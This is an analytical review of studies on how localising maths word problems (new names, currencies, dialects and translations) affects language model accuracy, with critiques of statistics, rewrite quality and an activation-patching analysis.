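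The disagreement shrinks when the comparison uses the same models and a prompt that works properly. Gemma 2 9B lost an average of 1.7 points in Karim and colleagues' test and 1.3 in Tomar and colleagues' one-shot test. LLaMA 3.1-8B lost 4.5 and 4.3 points, respectively. The match is partly luck, because strict scoring tends to widen gaps and the two studies used different countries. For LLaMA 3.1-70B, the average loss was 3.2 points in one study and between 0.2 and 4.0 in the other, depending on the one-shot prompt.

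The rewrites also differ. Karim and colleagues' sets contain some ambiguous or badly spaced problems, which could add to the losses. Azime and colleagues made fewer kinds of change, which may have led to fewer errors, but that doesn't explain why two of their models improved.

Improvements are less surprising given the results of Thakur and colleagues, who reworded problems without adding cultural content, for example by making the request more polite or addressing the reader as an artist. They had a language model discard any version whose answer had changed, which left about 20 rewordings per problem on average across three benchmarks. LLaMA 3.1-8B solved only 18.8% of the GSM8K problems in every wording, but 97.4% in at least one. It could therefore solve many of the problems it failed in the original wording when they were worded differently.

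Those extremes exaggerate how fragile the model is, because getting all 20 versions right is much harder than getting one right, and a model has 20 chances to succeed at least once. Thakur and colleagues also haven't measured whether people would agree with the language models that checked the rewordings and marked the answers. Even so, their results make it plausible that one rewrite with African names could raise a model's score for reasons unrelated to Africa. None of the three localisation studies had a control rewrite to rule this out.

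### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published results for the frontier models of 2026 on the problems from Karim and colleagues or Tomar and colleagues. In October 2026, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues released a related dataset of localised templates in 15 languages, described in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*. But they tested only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and chose them to study differences between languages, not to find the best performers.

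The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested models, including several newer ones, on English problems with new English names. They also tested problems with new numbers and the old names. The scores for both changes are averages over five sets.

| Model | Original | New names | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.8% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% | 96.3% | 94.4% |
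| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 96.4% | 91.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 98.4% | 97.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4% | 96.2% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4% | 94.7% | 81.5% |

Changing the names lowered these models' accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points. With 248 problems, 1.7 points is about four problems, so the differences between models mean little. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more, especially for GPT-4.1, which lost 15 points. Harder arithmetic may explain some of this, but the results suggest that changing names has a minor effect by comparison.

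Xu and colleagues kept extended reasoning to a minimum, so the same models' performance might drop less in normal use. Even the newest models they tested are no longer among the most capable.

*Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) also found little effect from names, but on a different task. It put common names from other languages, spelled in English letters, into English questions that required a model to recall a fact. Accuracy stayed about the same whatever the origin of the names. This is only indirect evidence about word problems, because the questions tested recall instead of arithmetic and had no unfamiliar currencies or foods.

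## Results when the problem is also translated

Swapping names and currencies in an English problem usually costs a model a few points at most. But a pupil in Cairo may well ask in Arabic, so the language changes along with the names. Separating the two effects takes three versions of each problem: the English original, a plain translation and a localised translation. The total loss then splits into two parts:

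English − localised = (English − translated) + (translated − localised)

The first part is the accuracy lost by changing the language, including any lost to translation mistakes, and the second is the accuracy lost by localising. Only Abo Mokh and colleagues, for Arabic, and Azime and colleagues, for African languages and French, appear to have published accuracy for both a translated and a localised version of the same problems.

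A Somali name makes an English sentence more unusual, but Metwally is a more ordinary name than Lloyd in an Egyptian sentence. One might therefore expect models to do better on the localised versions of the translated problems.

### Eleven models in Arabic

Abo Mokh and colleagues gave eleven models 250 problems in Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects, with and without cultural localisation, and let them write out their working. Most models did slightly worse on the localised versions, and average accuracy fell from 65.5% to 63.4%. The table shows each model's average over the six varieties of Arabic.

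| Model | Translated | Localised | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas-Chat-2B | 25.1% | 19.9% | 5.2 |
| Nile-Chat-4B | 32.8% | 27.9% | 4.9 |
| Atlas-Chat-9B | 60.0% | 58.1% | 1.9 |
| Cohere R7B Arabic | 66.1% | 63.7% | 2.4 |
| Jais2-8B | 65.7% | 60.7% | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.8% | 63.8% | 2.0 |
| Gemma4-2B | 65.8% | 64.7% | 1.1 |
| Gemma4-4B | 79.1% | 78.0% | 1.1 |
| Gemma4-26B | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.2 |
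| Qwen-3.6 | 85.5% | 84.9% | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.1% | 89.7% | −0.6 |

Eleven models and six varieties make 66 comparisons. The localised score was lower in 47 of them, higher in 17 and the same in two. The last five models in the table lost 0.5 points on average, and the other six lost 3.6.

Abo Mokh and colleagues observe that the loss varies with model size and that the flagship models lose little. Size can't be the whole explanation. Gemma4-2B, one of the smallest models in the table, solved as many translated problems as Jais2-8B, an Arabic-English model, but lost about one point while Jais lost five. Part of that difference could come from the different prompt and shorter answer limit used for the Gemma 4 models. Newer general-purpose models may also handle a change of names better than older or more specialised models of the same size.

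Nearly half of Jais's loss comes from Egyptian Arabic, where its score fell from 66.4% to 53.2%, a net drop of 33 problems out of 250. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the drop is significant at the 5% level and would remain so after a Bonferroni correction for all 66 comparisons unless more than about 90 of the 250 answers switched between right and wrong. But Jais lost nothing in Modern Standard Arabic, so the cause may be specific to this model and the Egyptian set. Reading the 33 or more answers that became wrong would be the quickest way to find out.

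GPT-5.4's gain is ten more correct answers out of 1,500. If about 6% of its outcomes changed between versions, as they did for the largest Gemma model, the results are consistent with anything from a loss of about half a percentage point to a gain of nearly two. They rule out a large loss but don't show that local names help.

### Dialect matters more than localisation

The choice of dialect affected accuracy far more than localisation did. The next table averages over all eleven models, except for the fourth column, which covers only the three strongest (Gemma4-26B, Qwen-3.6 and GPT-5.4). The last column gives the share of professional translations that needed major edits or retranslation after the in-house check.

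| Variety | Translated | Localised | Three strongest, translated | Translations corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati | 70.8% | 69.2% | 91.6% | 28.0% |
| Modern Standard | 70.0% | 66.7% | 87.3% | 49.6% |
| Jordanian | 69.1% | 67.3% | 91.7% | 30.8% |
| Egyptian | 66.1% | 62.8% | 88.1% | 16.4% |
| Saudi | 61.9% | 59.4% | 80.7% | 4.0% |
| Moroccan | 55.3% | 54.8% | 81.3% | 36.0% |

The largest average loss from localisation is 3.3 points, in Modern Standard and Egyptian Arabic. Before localisation, the gap between Emirati and Moroccan Arabic is already 15.5 points. For Qwen2.5-7B it is 38 points (76.8% against 38.8%), and even GPT-5.4 scored 8.8 points lower in Moroccan than in Jordanian. For a Moroccan pupil who writes in dialect, the dialect therefore reduces a model's accuracy much more than local details such as dirhams do.

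Specialised training seems to help models solve problems in dialect. Atlas-Chat-9B, a model adapted to Moroccan Arabic, solved 58.4% of the Moroccan translations, more than Jais2-8B or Gemma4-2B, although both beat it in Modern Standard Arabic.

The loss in Modern Standard Arabic is a little surprising, because only the names and numerals change in that version. Changing only the numerals lowered the score by less than a point in this test, although *1,729 vs. 1729* (2026) reports substantial drops in accuracy when numbers appear in scripts or formats that are rare in training data.

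The Saudi results are odder. Saudi and Emirati Arabic are fairly closely related, yet the three strongest models scored about 11 points lower in Saudi than in Emirati. They did no better in Saudi than in Moroccan, which is much further from the standard language. The in-house check also found the fewest mistakes in the Saudi set. Perhaps the Saudi translator was exceptionally good and the dialect is hard for models in some way that Emirati isn't. But the check may also have missed mistakes in the Saudi set that it caught elsewhere. The correction rates count the mistakes that the team fixed, so they don't directly measure how many remain.

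### How much translation errors can distort

Mistakes that remain after professional translation can easily be enough to explain an 11-point difference. The best evidence comes from MGSM, which was also translated by professionals. Peter and colleagues corrected it and released the new version as MGSM-Rev2.

Many of the mistakes are small changes to a phrase that the calculation depends on. In one problem, a glass costs $5 but every second glass costs 60% of that, so 16 glasses cost 8 × 5 + 8 × 3 = $64. The German version gives the discount on each additional glass, which makes the total 5 + 15 × 3 = $50. A model that reads the German correctly is therefore marked wrong. In another problem, the price of an orange changed from "5 less" than that of a watermelon to "5 times less".

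To find such mistakes without reading everything, the team picked out the translated questions that most of the strong models failed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translated each of these again and checked that the new version kept the relevant facts. If the models still failed on the new version, the team repeated the process or reworded the English question where it seemed ambiguous. They changed 22 of the 250 English questions. One of these asks how many quilt blocks Gene has if he has taken four holidays a year since he was 23 and is now 34. The answer is 44 or 48, depending on whether both the first and the last year count.

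They also repaired the marking program, and ran all four combinations of old and new questions with old and new marking. For GPT-5, the contributions depend on the language:

| GPT-5 | Original | New marking only | New questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 80.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 98.4% |
| Japanese | 91.2% | 91.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Swahili | 95.2% | 95.2% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

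In Japanese, the whole improvement came from repairing the questions. Before the repairs, GPT-5 appeared to be worse at maths in French and Japanese than in Swahili, which has far less text for models to learn from. That result should have looked suspicious, as the Saudi scores do.

The gap nearly disappeared for strong models partly because of how the translations were repaired. Peter and colleagues repaired questions until strong models could solve them, so near-perfect scores from those models were to be expected. The repairs might also have made some questions easier when the translation was correct but hard for models, though the team say that they added no mathematical information, and the examples they print are real mistakes. The method can also miss mistakes that don't stop models from solving a question. One translation changed Tuesday to Thursday, but most models still interpreted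 it as intended, so the team found the mistake only by reading.

That objection doesn't apply to the gaps that remain after the repairs, and smaller models do seem to do worse in some languages. Gemma 3 12B was 13.2 points worse in Swahili than in English before the repairs and 12.0 points worse after them. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, the same gap fell from 22.0 points to 18.4.

Abo Mokh and colleagues translated the corrected English questions into Arabic, which could have introduced new mistakes. GPT-5 solved at least 98.4% of the corrected problems in every language, while the later GPT-5.4 solved between 84% and 93% of the plain Arabic translations. The gap could come from leftover mistakes, the Arabic itself, or the settings, since GPT-5 ran with its defaults and GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode off. Running GPT-5.4 on the English questions with the same settings would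 have helped narrow down the cause.

Remaining translation mistakes distort the measured loss from localisation much less. Both Arabic versions use the same translation, so a question that has lost its "not" is usually wrong in both and cancels out. If a tenth of the translations were unsolvable, a real localisation loss of 2 points would show up as about 1.8. Mistakes don't cancel out this way in the comparison between dialects, because each dialect had its own translator.

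### Who did the translating

An accurate translation can still favour some models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a test on GSM8K problems in Greek, with 250 human translations and a larger machine-translated set. A base model solved 95.6% of the human translations and 90.7% of the machine translations, but three versions of the same model with further training scored 1.1 to 2.8 points higher on the machine translations. Their training examples came from the same family of commercial models as the machine translations, so they had apparently adapted to that family's style of Greek.

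This doesn't always happen. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) compares human and machine translations of school-test questions across 43 languages, and finds that neither of two recent models, one Claude and one GPT, was less accurate on the machine translations. The type of translation may matter mainly for smaller models, or for those whose training resembles the translator's output. A localisation test can avoid this issue by having the same person or model translate both the original and localised versions.

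### African languages, with answers only

The African test has less of this protection because its plain versions are human translations, while its localised versions were edited by Gemini. Azime and colleagues required each edited problem to be more than 80% similar to the plain translation, but a problem can pass that check even if the edit dropped a "not". If Gemini damaged five of 250 problems, the localised score could fall by up to two percentage points relative to the plain score, because the plain versions would not contain the same errors.

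The largest effect that Azime and colleagues report is a drop of 9% for GPT-4o-mini, presumably in percentage points, which would be about 22 problems in one language. But they tested six models in 17 languages, and the largest of about a hundred differences is bound to be partly due to chance. If 15% of outcomes changed between versions and localisation had no effect, the largest drop would still be around six points. The reported drop is larger than that, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much GPT-4o-mini loses in a typical language.

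The direction of the effect is also unsettled. In the preprint, Azime and colleagues say that Aya-expanse-32b did better on the plain translations, LLaMA-3-70B did better with local names, and Gemma 2 27B did about equally well on both. In the version published in July 2026, they say that every model except Gemma did better on the plain translations.

A more serious limit is that all three prompts asked for only the final answer, as in the English part of the study, and the resulting scores were very low. In the published chart, GPT-4o-mini scores under 30% in every language. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scores under 7%, even in French.

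At that level, a model is probably solving only the easiest problems and some that it happens to remember. Local names may well cause more errors when the model has no room to work out who owes what to whom, or they may make no difference to problems it would have failed anyway. Either way, the 9% is weak evidence about normal use.

The models also often failed to answer with a number as instructed in these languages, so Azime and colleagues reported each model's best score across the three prompts instead of its average. They used the average for the English problems, where the models followed the instruction more often. Comparing the English scores with the others would therefore favour the other languages. And if a model gave a bare number more often in one version of the problems than in the other, the gap between its scores would partly measure how well it followed instructions.

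### What other languages add

Other multilingual studies from 2026 cover only part of the design. Suchdev and Lovato localised problems in seven languages but didn't test whether models could solve them. Xu and colleagues changed names and numbers but kept the American currency and settings.

Some tests change only the language, which gives a loss to compare with the loss from localisation. Xiao, Ni'mah and colleagues (2026), in *MATH-IDN*, translated 500 problems from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K, into Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Buginese. GPT-4.1 drafted the translations and native speakers corrected them. LLaMA 3.1-8B solved 60.8% in English and 37.6% in Sundanese, a loss of 23.2 points. The same model lost 4.5 points on average when Karim and colleagues localised English word problems. The two sets differ too much for an exact comparison, but changing the language seems to reduce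 this model's accuracy several times as much as changing the names and money.

The loss varies a lot between models, however. Gemma 2 9B lost at most 5.8 points in any of the four languages, and scored 4.8 points higher in Indonesian than in English.

Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate the problems back into English to see whether the models had trouble with the maths or with the language. Llama-SEA-LION, a model adapted to South-East Asian languages, scored 42.0% in Buginese and 58.2% on the back-translations, close to its 61.2% on the English originals. Most of its loss therefore came from trouble understanding the question. The back-translations may be unusually good, since GPT-4.1 had also drafted the Buginese versions. Nobody seems to have tried the same check on localised problems. It would show whether a name like Metwally still causes errors in an English sentence.

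### Model size and the newest models

In Arabic, the small and specialised models lost two to five points from localisation, while the strongest models lost less than a point or gained slightly. The English results fit this pattern only loosely, because several strong models from 2024 and early 2025 lost two or three points. The African results can't settle whether the pattern holds more generally, because the models worked under a handicap that affects some much more than others.

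GPT-5.4 is the strongest model in any of these paired tests, but it is no longer among the most capable models available. It and the other strong models ran with reasoning off. Reasoning might remove the small remaining loss, but no published test has compared performance with and without reasoning on translated and localised versions of the same problems. There are also no paired results for any Claude model or for Gemini.

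The largest gap in the evidence is for languages with little training text. Strong models have been tested on paired problems only in Arabic, which has a great deal of text online, at least in its standard form. For Wolof and Luganda, the only paired results come from older models that had to answer without writing out their working. A frontier model might handle local names in Luganda as easily as GPT-5.4 handled them in Jordanian Arabic, but nobody has tested this.

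## Finding out why accuracy falls

A drop of two or three points on localised problems has at least five plausible causes, and each predicts a different pattern of losses.

| Suspected cause | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Memorised originals | Any rewording lowers accuracy, even swapping one American name for another |
| Unfamiliar words | Rare local words do more harm than common ones, and explaining the word removes the loss |
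| More tokens | Long or rare American names do as much harm as local ones |
| Currency and numeral conventions | The loss is concentrated in problems with local money or digits |
| Thin regional training data | Losses are largest for countries that seldom appear in training text |

Comparing original problems with fully localised ones can't separate these causes, because substituting a Somali name changes the wording, introduces an unfamiliar word and adds several tokens all at once. The most useful tests therefore change one thing at a time.

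### Names, money, places and digits

Abo Mokh and colleagues made versions of their Arabic problems that changed only the names, only the currency, only the places or only the numerals. The table shows what each change did to the three Gemma 4 models, with the six varieties of Arabic pooled.

| What changed | Pairs | Solved only before | Solved only after | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
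| Names | 3,570 | 159 | 152 | −0.2 |
| Currency | 1,566 | 100 | 53 | −3.0 |
| Places | 519 | 14 | 15 | +0.2 |
| Numerals | 3,987 | 103 | 114 | +0.3 |
| All four | 3,582 | 180 | 136 | −1.2 |

New names changed the outcome in 8.7% of pairs, and new currencies did so in 9.8%. The name changes helped about as often as they hurt, as expected from the noise floor. Only the currency changes clearly hurt more often than they helped.

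The split of 100 to 53 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same 90 or so money problems appear up to 18 times each, once for every model and variety. If the pairs were independent, a split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 5,000 tries, but three problems that every model lost in every variety would be enough to produce the whole net loss. The result is still worth taking seriously because it also shows up in the averages for all eleven models. Changing the currency lowered their accuracy by 1.2 points over the full 250 problems, compared with 0.9 for numerals, 0.7 for names and 0.1 for places. Only about a third of the problems mention money, so the loss on those must be a little over three points. In Modern Standard Arabic, where the amounts stay in dollars, the currency loss disappears, as expected.

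It is less clear why changing the currency lowers accuracy. The amount of new text can't be the whole reason, since a currency change and a name change each alter about 11 characters per problem. But a currency change affects more separate words (4.2 against 2.4), and those words stand next to the numbers. It also makes some prices implausible. Testing a version in euros would help narrow down the cause. If euros lower accuracy as much as dinars do, the models are reacting to the change of wording or the loss of the dollar sign, and the Jordanian setting has little effect.

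Karim and colleagues report something similar for their English problems. Words about money and commerce appear in 35.2% of all the problems but in 44.8% of those that models got wrong. For food words, the figures are 14.4% and 22.2%, while words for people are slightly less common among the errors than overall. This fits the Arabic result, but problems about money may simply be harder. Questions about discounts and change often take more steps than questions about a boy's age, so models may fail more of them even when the prices are in dollars. Comparing accuracy on the original and localised versions for each type of word would show whether localisation adds to the difficulty, and the team already has the scores to do this.

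### New names against new numbers

Xu and colleagues changed names in nine languages, so their results offer a good test of whether names affect accuracy. The English swap is close to a control rewrite, whereas in the African languages a local name often replaces a respelled English one. If local names confuse models, accuracy should fall more in the African languages than in English. The figures below are medians over the 17 models with names-only scores.

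| Language | Median change with new names (points) |
|---|---|
| English | −1.6 |
| French | −1.7 |
| Japanese | −2.3 |
| Chinese | +1.3 |
| Swahili | −0.2 |
| Amharic | +1.3 |
| Igbo | +0.9 |
| Yoruba | +0.2 |
| Twi | +0.1 |

The result was nearly the opposite of that prediction. Accuracy fell more in English than in any of the five African languages, and it rose slightly in four of them. This could be partly because weak models score so low in Twi or Yoruba that their accuracy has little room to fall. But Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model in the test, also lost less accuracy in the African languages (1.1 points on average) than in English (1.7).

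Memorisation of the original problems could explain why accuracy fell in English, since the English text has been online longest and in the most copies. It doesn't explain why accuracy rose in Chinese but fell in Japanese, because both translations were published in the same collection. A difference of a point or two is a few problems out of 248, and a name that fits badly into a Japanese or French sentence could account for some of them.

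Changing the numbers lowers accuracy far more. GPT-4.1 dropped 15 points in English, not far from the average loss of 12.5 points across the 17 models. The new sums may simply be harder, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models had memorised the old answers.

Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort two models' errors on the new-number problems into language misunderstandings, logical errors and arithmetic errors, with more than one allowed per answer. In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash made arithmetic errors on 14.8% of the problems and logical errors on 4.8%. It had failed only 3.2% of the originals, so most of those arithmetic errors must be new. DeepSeek V3 made arithmetic errors on 4.0%, and its accuracy fell by 5.7 points, compared with 13.7 for Gemini. Harder sums therefore seem to explain most of Gemini's loss. Memory may still play a part, since a model that has memorised an intermediate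 result doesn't have to calculate it. Replacing the numbers with others of the same length that need as much carrying would help show whether it does.

The size of the numbers matters for localisation because realistic foreign prices often have more digits. A tester who replaces a $2 egg price with a realistic one in Somali shillings changes the country and also makes the multiplication longer.

### The argument over GSM-Symbolic

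Researchers had a similar dispute before anyone localised the problems. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models did worse on new versions of 100 GSM8K problems, and proposed that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. They tested models that are now old, but the objections to their evidence also apply to today's localisation tests.

The first objection was statistical. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to compare each model's 50 scores on the new versions with its single score on the originals, and found significant differences for all but a few models. This test treats the original score as exact, although it comes from only 100 problems. If a model solves 95 of the originals and averages 91% on the new versions, with the 50 scores typically about 2 points from that average, the t-test puts the gap at an apparently overwhelming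 14 standard errors, even though luck on the 100 originals could easily have moved the 95 by two points either way. Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2025 that the test should allow for uncertainty in both the original and new scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that extensive significance testing would add little to their main point.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the original 25 models, all of them open-weight. They used a statistical model that gives each problem its own baseline difficulty:

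log-odds(correct) = a + b·V + u

Here V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and u is the baseline for that problem. A negative *b* means that new versions are harder for the model than their originals. To see how far *b* could vary by chance, they refitted the equation 2,000 times on random resamples of the problems. For 8 of the 20 models, *b* differed significantly from zero, before any correction for running 20 tests.

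They also found that the new versions contain larger numbers, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had denied. They measured a problem's load by adding the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. A problem containing 16 and 2 has a load of 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5, and changing the 16 to 160 raises it to 2.5. When they added this load to the equation, the effect of being a new version was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

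The wording of the prompt mattered too. For five of the eight models, the significant effect vanished under all four other prompts the team tried, two of which asked for a short Python program instead of written working. With only 100 original problems, a test can easily miss a real loss of two or three points, so these results don't rule out a loss in the other 12 models, but they do make the general claim about copied reasoning much weaker.

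A second objection concerned the rewrites themselves. In the original study's most famous result, adding an irrelevant sentence to each problem lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tried to repeat this with GPT-4o and two newer Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable distracting sentences, and the drop was about as large as before. Many of its sentences were relevant, however. In a basketball problem, for example, it added that three of a player's baskets had been reclassified from three points to two.

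GPT-5.5 then kept only the sentences that clearly made no difference, which left 117. On these problems, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero. However, the filter was itself a language model, so it may have removed sentences that confuse language models along with those that are truly ambiguous. The other auditor, Opus, would have kept about three times as many, and the drop on its selection was also indistinguishable from zero. Having people solve the discarded problems could show how many were unfair.

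### Unfamiliar words and extra tokens

An unfamiliar word clearly causes errors when the solver needs its meaning, for example to know how many legs a *gorgor* has. There is much less evidence that it causes errors when the solver can ignore it. Most names in these problems only identify a person, such as the owner of some eggs, and changing them had little effect in either Arabic or the African languages. A simple way to test the remaining words is to add an explanation in brackets, such as "*gorgor* (a bird of prey)", and to explain the corresponding word in the original so that the same amount of text is added to both versions.

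Karim and colleagues suggest that models may handle local vocabulary less well because tokenisers break it into more pieces. But in their Moldovan example, the text grew by 5.5% in characters (from 452 to 477) and by only 4.8% in tokens, so the Moldovan names are longer but no more fragmented. They counted tokens with OpenAI's tokeniser, but most of the 14 models they tested come from other companies, whose tokenisers may divide the names differently. They acknowledge that the example can't show an effect on reasoning.

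To check whether tokenisation contributes to the fall in accuracy, a tester could count the tokens in every problem with each model's own tokeniser and see whether the rewrites that gained the most tokens are also the ones the model fails after solving the original. The equation used by Długosz and colleagues would work here, with extra tokens replacing the load of the numbers. Rare words tend to be long, so the test also needs some long American names and some short local ones to separate the two effects. Tokenisation is a plausible mechanism, but so far there is hardly any evidence for it in word problems.

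### Regional training data and Mistral Saba

If scarce regional data were the main cause, Pakistan should be one of the easier countries in Karim and colleagues' test. It has a very large population and English is an official language, so it presumably appears in far more English text than Suriname or Solomon Islands. Yet Pakistan's average loss was 2.5 points, level with Somalia's and higher than the other four countries'. This doesn't support the idea, but it doesn't refute it either, because the countries' losses differ by less than a point and each country has its own dictionary with its own mistakes.

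The main evidence offered that regional training data helps is Mistral Saba, which its developer trained on text from the Middle East and South Asia. Karim and colleagues say that familiarity with the region helped it outperform some larger models on the Pakistani problems. Its smallest drop in accuracy was on those problems, at 0.25 points, but that is a difference of three problems (48 lost and 45 gained), and the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 1.8 points to a gain of 1.3. It had no such advantage on the Haitian problems, where its loss was four problems. It also did no better in a Pakistani setting than in an American one.

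Some of this model's apparent success comes from other models doing worse. LLaMA 3.1-70B led it by 91% to 87% on the originals, but the two were level on the Pakistani versions.

A fairer test is whether Saba's advantage over the other 13 models is larger in Pakistan than elsewhere. On the Pakistani problems, Saba lost 0.25 points, while the other models lost an average of 2.6. In the other five countries, Saba lost about 1.0 and the others 2.3. Its advantage was therefore about 1.1 points larger in Pakistan, or 13 problems out of 1,198. That is the direction we would expect if regional training helps, but chance could easily produce a difference this small, especially as the team singled out this model and country after seeing 84 results. A convincing test would compare two versions of one model, with and without the regional training, on Pakistani problems and on control rewrites.

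Thin training data in a *language* is a separate explanation, and the evidence for it is strong. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 misunderstood the language in 1.2% of the English problems and 62.0% of the Twi ones, while its arithmetic errors stayed between 2.4% and 6.0% in all nine languages. A model can evidently have far too little Twi data to follow the question, yet lose no further accuracy when Carla is given a Twi name.

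### What 18,887 errors can and can't show

Karim and colleagues also sorted every error in their study by type, using a language model for most of the labelling. Of 18,887 errors, 54.7% were in mathematical reasoning and 34.5% were in calculation. Only 8.5% were explicitly cultural, involving a family relationship, a unit or a currency. The team concludes that cultural adaptation affects reasoning well beyond these cultural errors.

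The total can't show this, because it includes errors on the original problems and errors that a model would have made in any version. For example, in one localised problem from the Jordanian set, two pairs of heels together cost five dinars less than some boots. The first pair costs 33 dinars and the second twice as much. A model worked out that the heels cost 99 dinars, but then gave 99 as the price of the boots without adding the five. This mistake has no obvious connection with the Jordanian setting.

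Subtracting the errors on the originals gives a better idea of what localisation added. The table compares them with the average for the six localised sets, rounded to whole errors. (The paper prints 890 calculation errors for the originals, but its own percentages and total require 898.)

| Type of error | Originals | Average localised set | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | 1,362 | 1,495 | 133 |
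| Calculation | 898 | 938 | 40 |
| Family relationship | 65 | 131 | 66 |
| Unit or currency | 0 | 124 | 124 |
| Misread problem | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| Other or unclear | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 2,325 | 2,760 | 435 |

By this count, about 44% of the added errors are explicitly cultural, five times the share in the headline figure. This would suggest that localisation lowers accuracy mostly where a local word affects the calculation, and that its wider effect on reasoning is modest.

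The labels aren't reliable enough to establish why accuracy falls. None of the more than 2,300 errors on the originals is labelled as a unit error, a misread problem or unclear, which is hard to believe when the problems are full of feet, minutes and dollars. The labelling model's input presumably showed which version was being judged, and the model may have labelled errors as currency errors whenever "HTG" appeared. People checked only 50 of the labels.

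The error counts for individual models also have a fault. LLaMA 3.1-70B has 3,276 errors and the much weaker 8B version has 3,272, with almost the same number of each type. The larger model's accuracy implies only about 1,000 errors, so the smaller model's errors seem to have been entered for both models.

The number of relationship errors is still a useful lead. The Solomon Islands set has 195, against 65 for the originals. Each problem can contribute at most 14 errors, one per model, so the extra 130 must come from at least ten problems. The ambiguous problem about a getaway for a father-in-law therefore can't explain the whole increase, and someone should read the others.

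A more informative analysis would use only the problems that a model solved in one version and failed in the other. It would also replace the local words in the working with neutral labels, so that whoever judged it couldn't tell which version it came from. Even then, the type of error wouldn't reveal why the model made it, since an unfamiliar name and chance can both produce a wrong sum.

### Looking inside the model

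Abo Mokh and colleagues looked for the cause inside the three Gemma models. A model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which each layer updates. The researchers compared activations between versions of a problem, then changed some of them to see the effect on the answer.

**Measuring distances.** They ran a model on the translated problem and on the localised one, and measured how far apart the activations were:

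d(A, B) = √( (1/L) Σ ‖Aₖ − Bₖ‖² )

where Aₖ and Bₖ are the activations of the two runs at layer *k*, and L is the number of layers. When the model solved both versions, the average distance was 0.29. When it solved only one of them, the distance was 1.50. The researchers took this to mean that a changed answer goes with a changed path through the network.

The distance was also large (1.22) when the model failed both versions, so it may partly reflect how hard the problem is. The measurement also seems to include the model's written answer, because the team reports distances between repeated runs of the same prompt. Activations on an identical prompt are identical, so those distances must come from the text that follows it. A model that writes a different solution will therefore have different activations, whatever made the solution different. Localising a problem typically moved the activations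 only about 13% further than rerunning the same prompt.

**Replacing activations.** Distances can't show cause and effect, so the team turned to activation patching. It works like this for a problem that the model solves with Lloyd and dollars but fails with Metwally and pounds:

1. Run the version with Lloyd and save the activations at the words that differ.
2. Run the version with Metwally, but at one layer overwrite the activations at its changed words with the saved ones.
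3. Let the model finish its answer and check whether it is now correct.
4. Repeat for every layer, and then in the opposite direction.

If the local words caused the failure, restoring the activations of the original words should often repair it. At the best layer, the patched model was correct in 54.7% of cases. It was correct in 35.7% when the team instead overwrote an unrelated stretch of the problem of the same length. So the positions of the changed words matter, and disturbing the model somewhere doesn't fully explain the result.

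In the most revealing comparison, activations from a different problem restored correctness in 52.3% of cases, almost as often as the matching ones. Most of the benefit therefore does not come from restoring the particular name or currency that localisation removed. The team's criterion for strong evidence is that matched patching should beat all the controls, and a lead of 2.4 points, on what may be only a few hundred problems, barely meets it.

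The percentages are hard to interpret for two reasons. Choosing the best of many layers raises every figure, though it should raise the controls as well. And if the 54.7% combines both directions, the model was already right before patching in half of the runs, which would make the result much less impressive.

The paper is cautious about most of this, and allows that the useful signal may have nothing to do with specific entities. But the results don't support its summary's claim that localisation "fundamentally changes the model's reasoning pathway". In 72% of the pairs, the model solved both versions and its activations stayed close together. The patching covered only problems whose outcome had changed, many of which would probably have changed on a rerun. The paper also lacks the usual control, which is to patch pairs in which one Western name replaced another. If those pairs behave the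 same way, the finding is about changed words in general rather than culture.

### Surface matching or flawed rewrites

The best case for surface matching starts with the training data, which almost certainly include the originals. All 84 comparisons by Karim and colleagues favoured the originals. Accuracy also falls when nothing cultural has changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each lost almost two points when one English name replaced another, a change that shouldn't affect a solver that understands the problem. Their average losses on the culturally adapted sets were not much larger (2.3 and 2.2). The comparison is rough, but most of the loss seems to come from changing a familiar text.

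The strongest argument that flawed rewrites explain the fall in accuracy is that only a few would be enough. The average loss of about 2.2 points is 27 problems out of 1,198, in sets whose early templates had errors in about a quarter of cases. Known examples include travellers who may not be travelling and a price with a stray space before the decimal point. When researchers removed doubtful items or repaired translations in two other tests, gaps of 30 and 17 points nearly disappeared. Flawed rewrites may even explain the loss from new English names. Eight of the 17 models, some strong and some weak, lost between 1.5 and 1.9 points, or about four problems each. If memorisation were the cause, losses should vary more between models, whereas four faulty templates would lower every model's score by about the same amount.

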